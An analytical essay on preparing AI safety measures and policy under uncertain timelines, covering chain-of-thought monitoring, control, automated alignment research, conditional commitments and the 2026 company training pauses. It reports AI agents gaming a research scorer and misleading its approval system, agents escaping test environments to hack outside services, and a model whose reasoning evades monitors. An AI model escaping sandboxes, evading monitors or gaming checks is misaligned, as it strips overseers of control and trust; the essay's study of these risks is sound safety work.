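A breakthrough in quantum computing could give much less warning. A single paper can cut the estimated requirements severalfold, and whoever makes the discovery may not publish it. The Google-led team withheld the circuits for its elliptic-curve attack and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which warned defenders by letting them check the claim without showing attackers how to carry it out. But by June 2026, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports, an independent group had openly published a construction that needs comparable resources for the attack's central step. An intelligence agency that found such an attack, or built a quantum computer that could run it, would have good reason to publish nothing.

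Suppose the public gets two years' notice. An organisation that waited for it and then needed seven years to migrate would have five years in which attackers could read its messages as it sent them. Crypto-agility could shorten the migration to two years, which would be fast enough for signatures. But if messages must stay secret for 10 years, even an instant migration would leave those recorded in the previous eight years exposed.

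That is why NIST uses calendar dates instead of waiting for a sign. If the computer takes until 2060, many organisations will have paid for the migration earlier than they had to, but the new encryption will have protected their messages all along. The migration's carry-over is close to 100% unless someone breaks the new algorithms. Building a £20 billion barrier decades early would be a more expensive mistake, so it makes sense for London to rely on triggers instead of dates.

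AI planners are probably closer to the cryptographers' position, because forecasts can jump suddenly, outsiders can't check much of the evidence, and an AI company could keep a breakthrough to itself for months. The triggers in AI companies' safety policies can still start work that takes weeks, such as restricting access to a model, but work that takes five years needs a start date that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a sign in time.

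## What does an anytime plan look like in technical AI safety?

AI companies depend less on warning signs if they can install safeguards quickly. Google DeepMind made this an explicit aim in April 2025. Shah and colleagues thought someone could plausibly build AI by 2030 that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so they wanted safety measures the company could put in place whenever it needed them.

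A safeguard can be quick to install and still be no better in 2035 than it is today, so speed alone isn't enough to make a strategy an anytime one.

### Safeguards that fit today's models

DeepMind concentrates on measures that fit into the way companies already train and run their models. Some of these measures are meant to make the model behave as intended. People judge the model's actions with help from other AI systems, and the company trains the model on those judgements, paying special attention to situations likely to make it fail. Other measures limit the damage if the training doesn't work. For example, a monitoring system that takes little compute can check everything the model does and send only the most suspicious cases for more intensive review.

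Shah and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that forecasts vary widely and have a poor record. One well-known estimate of the median date for transformative AI moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years. A study of 95 predictions made before 2015 found that experts contradicted each other and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Given that record, a company can't rule out early arrival, so it needs something it can use soon, whatever date it thinks most likely.

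The paper acknowledges a drawback to this approach. Some research might lead to stronger and more general safety guarantees, but it could take many years and may not be ready in time. The methods that will be ready sooner are more improvised and have "rough edges". The paper leaves the slower research out of scope but doesn't argue against doing it. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2040, a field that has worked only on quick measures since 2025 will have wasted fifteen years in which it could have looked for those guarantees.

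Whether DeepMind's measures stay useful depends on how AI develops. If progress stalls, much of the research will matter less, but the danger will also be smaller. If a different kind of AI replaces today's, Shah and colleagues expect that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate. They argue that the current approach to building AI will probably continue, but they examine the evidence in detail only up to 2030. DeepMind's plan therefore suits early arrival well, but it is much less certain to suit arrival in the late 2030s.

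The approach also wouldn't work if AI improved in huge leaps. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Their plan allows for an occasional surprise in a narrow skill, as long as a model doesn't go from useless to reliable in one step. If progress is this smooth, DeepMind can test its safeguards on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without having to prepare for arbitrarily powerful AI.

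Smooth progress in this sense can still be very fast. Suppose a significant step in capability comes every six months and a team needs four months to test its safeguards against each one. If progress sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR measured in Anthropic's benchmark scores, the steps would come about every three months and the team would fall behind. Shah and colleagues would respond by using AI to speed up the safety work too.

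Using each generation of AI to help align the next requires AI that people can trust with the work. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it can't make the model try its best at research, and sabotaged research can be hard to detect. Shah and colleagues therefore say that only the first group of measures, those that make a model aligned, makes this approach possible.

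### A plan for AGI in 2027

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, planned for a much narrower case. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he imagines an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow his advice, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumes no scientific breakthroughs in safety, no major treaties and no change in the basic design of AI.

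He thinks the company has to do at least two things. It must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by very capable attackers. It must also make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't successfully scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals and getting away with it). People could then use that AI to do a century's worth of safety research in less than a year.

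Current models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, and may see a model planning something it shouldn't. Hobbhahn would make reading the chain of thought the main defence for as long as it stays readable and reflects the model's real reasons. To keep it readable and accurate, he would accept running costs up to twice as high for ordinary uses and five times as high for dangerous ones. If the text stops being reliable, he would have the company fall back on control, which means limiting what a model can do on the assumption that it is scheming. He wants the company to develop both defences now and use whichever isn't the main one as a backup.

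DeepMind's list of measures is similar, but the priorities are different. Hobbhahn puts monitoring, control and security first, and better training methods in a second layer, which he considers important but less urgent. He gives fundamental research a low priority because he thinks it is too risky a bet if AGI is two or three years away.

The table compares some of these measures. Most of the lead times and all the judgements about late arrival are rough estimates, since neither plan gives them.

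| Measure | Time to a first useful version | What is still useful if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Days or weeks | Little, if later models do their reasoning out of sight |
| Small detectors that flag bad behaviour | Months | The test data and experience, though each new model needs new detectors |
| Tests for scheming | Months | The methods, though models may outgrow particular tests |
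| Control that doesn't need readable reasoning | Months to years | Much of it, because it already assumes that the model is scheming |
| Strong security for model weights | Years | Nearly all of it |
| Research into why models scheme | Years | A good deal, if later models learn in similar ways |
| Foundational theory | Many years | Possibly most of it |

Most of the quickest measures in the table would keep the least value. A company that expects AI in 2027 can accept that, but one that doesn't know the date also needs some of the slower measures.

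Hobbhahn considers security essential even if AI arrives early, but the work is slow. He thinks companies probably can't reach the highest security level within two or three years. Some protections needed once AI automates their research may also take years to develop, so companies would have to start on them before they seem necessary. He wrote the plan when 2027 was still two years away. A company that adopted it in November 2026 would be too late for some of the security work if his 2027 date is right.

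Hobbhahn calls his plan low-effort and points out some inconsistencies in it. A company that refuses to wait more than three months, for example, may also refuse to pay five times as much for readable reasoning. The plan's biggest gap is probably the period after 2027. If the first automated researchers arrive in 2033, a company would have six more years, and Hobbhahn doesn't say how it should use them.

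### Can AI researchers finish the slow work?

Both plans leave foundational research for later because people may not finish it in time. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025) that unfinished research can be valuable even if AI arrives soon. Once AI systems can do research, people will have to decide what those systems should work on. If human researchers have already worked out part of a theory, they can direct the AI to complete it. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which directions are promising.

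Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and make decisions. Human researchers might need decades to make such theory practical. He says his argument holds even if there is no significant chance that AI will arrive late.

In effect, Nesov is saying that slow research is more useful than people assume if AI arrives early. How much this matters depends on how much of its value the research keeps when unfinished. The earlier comparison between a slow project and a quick one assumed a 50% chance that AI arrives first and three times the leverage for early work. Under those assumptions, a slow project that is useless when unfinished has to do more than four times as much good as the quick one to be the better choice. The multiple falls to 3.6 if the unfinished project keeps a tenth of its value, and to 2.7 if it keeps half.

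A commenter on Nesov's post put the loss at "probably a factor of 10", which would make being able to hand over the work only a minor reason to choose the slow project. For someone certain that AI will arrive early, the slow project would have to be 30 times as good as the quick one would be if AI arrived late. The factor of 10 is a guess, but Nesov gives no figure, and his argument shows only that unfinished research has some value.

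The same commenter raised the opportunity cost. An hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on monitoring, on today's models or on policy. Researchers who enjoy theory also have a motive to believe that it will be useful after all. (People who work on monitoring presumably have a similar motive to believe the opposite.)

If the ideas behind agent foundations are mistaken, passing unfinished research on to AI could also entrench the mistake. The commenter suggested giving AI researchers less but better guidance, perhaps about how to check results. Another commenter objected that the AI doing the work may itself be misaligned. That would be a serious problem for Nesov's argument, because few people could tell whether a long and unfamiliar proof about ideal agents had a deliberate flaw. It would be a problem for Shah and Hobbhahn too, since they also expect AI to do much of the later safety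 research.

The longest dispute was about who will control the computing power. One commenter argued that AI agents will pursue a line of research only if the leaders of an AI company choose it, or let the agents choose. A researcher with an unpopular theory should therefore build credibility with the companies, or the theory may never get any computing time.

Another replied that company leaders hardly matter. Several companies have similar models, and if even one keeps selling access, outsiders can use AI for whatever research they like. Others doubted that this would last. Companies may keep more computing power for themselves once AI can speed up their own research, and they may stop selling their best models if hackers could do too much damage with them. If progress accelerates, being 90 days behind might be like having GPT-2 when the leaders have GPT-4. Foundational theory, Nesov's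 favourite example, probably needs less computing power than most AI research, so this objection applies less to it than to large experiments.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Nesov's argument depends on AI being able to make progress on a half-finished line of research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested related abilities using the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

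In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and spent about 30 minutes training the model on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if it had become noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

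The agents improved the scores for all ten behaviours. Their top-ranked methods also improved results on another benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the human and agent results as a direct comparison.

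In a further test, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten behaviours in the study, so the two versions could differ a lot in other ways.

These results give Nesov some support, because published work strongly influenced what the agents tried. On the problem of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their methods built on the approach of one earlier paper. When the team removed the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%, though the team ran each version only once. The influence of published work also makes the worry about wrong directions more realistic, since the agents could presumably have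 followed a bad literature too. But thirty runs that started from a particular human idea did only about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a much less tidy task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data has changed in ways that a model can't handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work.

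They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help, and had started with hypotheses similar to the original authors' first ideas. But they dropped the promising ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

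Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Hobbhahn had predicted that in 2026 AI would sometimes produce research that a top conference would accept. These two failures don't disprove that, but they suggest that such research wasn't yet common.

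The difference between the studies probably comes mostly from the feedback. Chen's agents got a score after every attempt and could keep whatever worked, while Kirgis's agents had to decide whether an idea had failed or they had just tested it badly. Foundational theory is much closer to Kirgis's case, since no benchmark can measure whether a new theory of agency is any good. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research that people find hard to supervise.

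The second study is more worrying for Nesov's purposes, because he wants people to supply AI with good research directions and these agents abandoned the reasonable directions they already had. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, so a carefully written prompt might not have been enough. Someone preparing work for AI to continue should probably write down how to recognise success and what would justify giving up, as well as the theory itself. Postponing projects that are mostly engineering also makes sense, as one of Nesov's commenters suggested, because AI can already do much of that work cheaply. Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 paid to the human researchers.

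Both studies could soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and Nesov's argument is about future AI. If better models can judge open-ended research, unfinished theory will be worth more than these results suggest.

### When a safeguard stops working

Some of the quickest safeguards depend on features of today's models that nobody designed for safety. One such feature is readable reasoning, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls "a new and fragile opportunity". The paper's co-authors include Hobbhahn and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

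*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. The design of current models forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult problems, and they struggle to leave things out even when told to. The paper also lists ways monitoring could stop working: models might drift away from ordinary English, training might teach them to hide their thinking, or companies might switch to designs that do more of the reasoning internally.

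In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, the text revealed significantly less about misbehaviour than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The trade news site Forkast reports that a measure of a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. A model with more control can more easily leave out what a monitor is looking for.

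It is less clear how much danger this adds. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors, but mostly in tests where the model was told to do so. It saw no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. These findings are reassuring about Astra's behaviour so far, but they are weaker evidence about how a later model would behave if it had the same ability and a reason to use it.

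Astra's design may be part of the explanation. It uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more reasoning before it produces any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all.

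Twenty months passed between Hobbhahn's plan and Astra's release. He had allowed for this possibility, and a company that followed his advice would by now have control measures to fall back on. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI instead said it would release the model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. More monitoring may catch some of what a single check misses, but it can't reveal evidence that the model never wrote down.

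A company has to start building the replacement well before the first safeguard fails. Suppose it releases a new model every six months, each has a 30% chance of making chain-of-thought monitoring unreliable, and the replacement takes a year to build. If the company waits for the failure, it will go a year without adequate protection. If it starts now, it will have a six-month gap only if the next model causes the failure. On average, starting now reduces the gap from twelve months to less than two.

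Less readable reasoning would also make it harder to hand safety research over to AI. Chen and colleagues found that 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved its proposals. The team caught them with an AI monitor that read the agents' chains of thought and actions, and the team says the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. With a model like Astra, the same monitor might miss more. The team also kept some test data out of the agents' reach, which works even if no one can read their reasoning.

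## What can governments and AI companies prepare now for use whenever it is needed?

Technical safeguards work only while a company chooses to use them. Governments and companies can also prepare rules and procedures, such as a way to report accidents, a plan for stopping a training run, or a law that lets officials block a dangerous model. These can take anywhere from weeks to a decade to set up.

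Soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the AI governance researcher Siméon Campos tried to sort this work by whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. If it came before, he thought a few existing companies would probably build it, so people should focus directly on those companies. He was 70% confident that national policy wouldn't have strong positive effects in that scenario. If AGI came later, he favoured building the safety community, including in China, and working with governments.

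Later events have supported his view that companies can move faster than governments. He thought only strong rules, such as a requirement to isolate the best models from outside networks during training, would reduce the worst risks. OpenAI began doing something similar in 2026 after an accident, not because of a law.

Other parts are out of date. Campos advised against publicising the risks of AGI, in case governments joined the race. He said this advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI, and by autumn 2026 AI companies had signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His list of likely builders also left out Anthropic.

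He gave a probability that each strategy would be more promising on one side of 2030 than the other, but he didn't estimate by how much. Lead times are more useful to a planner. Some of the lead times in the table come from the cases below. The rest, and all the judgements of value, are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to a first useful version | Value if AI arrives early | Value if AI arrives late |
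|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan for stopping a training run | Days or weeks | High | High, if staff keep practising |
| Incident reporting | Weeks if voluntary, a year or more by law | Moderate | High, because the record grows |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | About a month, if the company agrees | High | High, if companies can't withdraw the access |
| Conditional commitments | Weeks to write, longer to build the safeguards | High, if the safeguards are ready | Low, unless a law backs them |
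| Tools for verifying a slowdown | Probably years | Low, unless work has already begun | High |
| New laws | One to several years | Low to moderate | High |
| Treaties | Many years | Low | Possibly the highest |

### Incident reports and outside evaluators

Voluntary reporting was slow in 2026. Google disclosed in September, and only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a security test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported similar accidents. An alert from Google in May might have led them to check their test environments sooner.

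Outside evaluators can notice problems that a company misses or would rather not disclose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. About a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started.

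Such access helped METR and Redwood Research find several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). AI agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. Evaluators also need access after repairs are made so they can check them.

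### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to have a safeguard in place once an AI model reaches a measured capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help make a biological weapon until it has tested protections against that use. Because the promise doesn't depend on a date, people who disagree about timelines can still agree on it. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 would expect the promise not to restrict the company for a long time.

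The promise fails if the tests miss the capability, if the safeguard isn't ready in time, or if the company changes its mind, as Anthropic did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic released a new version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped the pledge. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

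AI companies were always likely to face competitors. A company that keeps a pledge to pause loses the most when its rivals are close behind, which is also when it is under the most pressure to hurry. A pledge that holds only while the company is comfortably ahead offers little protection in a close race.

The new policy relies partly on a roadmap of goals with target dates. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways round the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme for finding such workarounds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target of 1 January 2027 and says the company finished on 6 October. Like NIST's deadlines, target dates don't depend on anyone noticing a warning sign. But they aren't tied to what the models can do, so Anthropic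 could meet every target and still be unprepared for a model that improved faster than expected.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. Frequent revision helps a company keep up with its models, but it makes a promise meant to last until 2035 less likely to survive. If a promise has a 2% chance of disappearing at each revision and the company makes ten revisions a year, the promise has an 82% chance of surviving one year and a 13% chance of surviving ten.

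GovAI says that frameworks like the original policy became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The voluntary version was useful early on, and legislators had written part of it into law before Anthropic withdrew its pledge.

OpenAI kept its commitment when it was tested. It first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the current version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

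On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule this out for Astra. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. During one evaluation, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

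OpenAI was right to act before it was sure. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have kept developing Astra under the old security rules for another 25 days. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. The process took less than a month. Nobody knows whether the company would have waited if the safeguards had needed six months.

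### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which gives planners their first evidence on whether AI companies can stop at short notice. In the table, reinforcement learning (RL) means training by trial and reward, and pretraining means the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

| Pause | What set it off | How fast the company acted | What stopped | What resumed |
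|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | At once, by its own account, though Hugging Face had noticed the break-in about a week before OpenAI announced its role | Research runs in which top models could execute code or reach the internet, and RL training of models meant for release | RL training after two weeks, and the largest planned run on 28 August |
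| OpenAI, August | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | By the next day | Astra work below the new security standard | Each piece of work once it met the standard |
| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Apparently the same day | Training of its most capable models | RL training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment first | Decided by late October | Pretraining of its next model | Due in January 2027 or later |

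OpenAI could stop quickly because it controlled the computers and needed nobody's permission. It was slower to notice that something was wrong, and Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems. The agents had also broken into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company has tried to shorten this delay. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rule that pauses work whenever staff are unsure is well suited to an emergency,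 when they won't have time to argue about the evidence.

The pauses were all partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic is continuing small-scale research. The August repairs weren't enough. Another model reached the internet 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September and used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training. Eleven days can be enough to patch software, but it is far too short for most research on why a model tries to escape.

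Anthropic's delay is longer and it had more time to plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 security issues, moved staff to security and monitoring, postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic was holding back a model because its protections weren't good enough, so a company can stop without a pledge. But planners can't count on a company doing so, because Anthropic could equally have decided to carry on.

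The public also had to rely on the companies' own accounts of the pauses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether the pause was still in effect. All these pauses were voluntary and lasted weeks, so they are good evidence that a willing company can stop briefly, but almost no evidence about an unwilling company or a year-long pause.

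### Building the brakes first

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the means of slowing AI development to be ready before anyone has to decide whether to use them. A slowdown across several companies needs shared standards and a way to check that everyone complies. Amodei points out that some of the necessary agreements are legally difficult without government support. If all this takes 18 months to arrange and nobody starts until the danger is obvious, the slowdown will begin 18 months after it was needed.

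Amodei once thought slowing down made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His September essay used the letter's phrase and proposed three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

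In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), regulators could extend the wait and could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own.

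The effect of a waiting period changes as AI improves. Suppose developing the next model takes 180 days of research without AI help. Suppose also that the newest model today makes that work twice as fast, and the previous one makes it 1.5 times as fast. Later, the newest model makes it ten times as fast and the previous one five times.

| Waiting period | Time to the next model today | Time to the next model later |
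|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 93.5 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 105 days | 36 days |
| 90 days | 112.5 days | 36 days |

In this example, Anthropic's 14-day wait slows research by about 4% today and 39% later, when AI does most of the work. A 60-day wait adds 17% to research time today and doubles it later. If the wait were any longer, the company would have to start its next project with a model two generations old. The rule therefore slows research only slightly while AI is an assistant and much more once AI does most of the work, and nobody has to forecast when that will happen.

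*Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. The essay also appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The post accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's team inside Anthropic could settle such doubts if it were free to publish what it found.

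In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the plan is a step in the right direction but far too small. He believes making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have a lead that long over China, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate the deal.

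Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In a passage of his essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies kept going, four to nine six-week delays would use up that lead. A country acting alone can therefore gain only months, not the years that Lifland wants.

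Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind the plan. Amodei hopes to lead the field so that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz considers those practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them isn't worth the acceleration.

OpenAI's leaders answered Amodei within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Enforcing such a limit would require an agreed way to measure the gap and inspectors to apply it.

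Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown should last, but both of their proposals need a reliable way to show that other companies and countries have slowed down too. Developing one has one of the longest lead times in the table, so it makes sense to start before settling the disagreement. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which would help in an emergency but wouldn't let either country check the other's training runs.

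### How long laws take

Amodei wants his principles in law, but he doesn't expect lawmakers to act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

The time that recent AI laws take to come into force varies a lot. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. But he had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and the whole effort, including that bill, took nearly two years. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

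The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. If the AI Futures forecasters are right, AI that beats top experts could easily arrive before the first postponed duties have been in force for a month. These duties would do little to prevent an AI takeover, but a law aimed at takeover could face the same delays.

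Legislators can help governments respond faster by granting powers before anyone needs them. Officials who already have the authority to block a training run can use it within days, whereas a parliament that starts drafting a bill during the emergency may need a year. The officials would need regular practice to stay ready, and staff who understand what they are stopping. Granting such powers early risks misuse, which is a good reason to follow Amodei's suggestion of a clear procedure for using them.

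Amodei would also make federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through negligence. Mowshowitz agrees with both. Existing liability law can be used immediately, and it covers harms that legislators didn't foresee. But a court can award damages only after harm has occurred, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Both therefore want regulation as well.

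### Resilience as a policy for uncertain dates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to put resilience first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They recognise that people who see AI differently won't agree on the probabilities, so they look for policies that would help under either view.

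"AI as Normal Technology" defines resilience as society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, including harm nobody predicted. The essay recommends stronger defences against cyberattacks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It opposes policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because concentrating it creates single points of failure.

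Much of this preparation is useful whenever transformative AI arrives. During its September pause, for example, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. The fix protects people from criminals now and from hostile AI later.

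The case for resilience is weaker if AI arrives suddenly, because resilience depends on a society surviving one accident and learning from it before the next. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and OpenAI improved its security afterwards. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

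Suppose institutions can cope with an accident up to four times as bad as the last one, and serious accidents happen once a year. If the potential damage doubles every six months, each accident is at most four times as bad as the one before, and the institutions keep up. If it doubles every two months, the next accident could be 64 times as bad, and learning from the last one would not prepare the institutions for it.

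Narayanan and Kapoor think such a jump is unlikely, because AI needs access to the real world to cause harm on that scale and people can control that access. But in the accidents of 2026, AI agents at several companies gained access that nobody had meant to give them, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that control. A society that lost control to AI would also have no chance to recover, so resilience can't replace evaluators, tested plans for stopping and legal powers that work before the harm is done.
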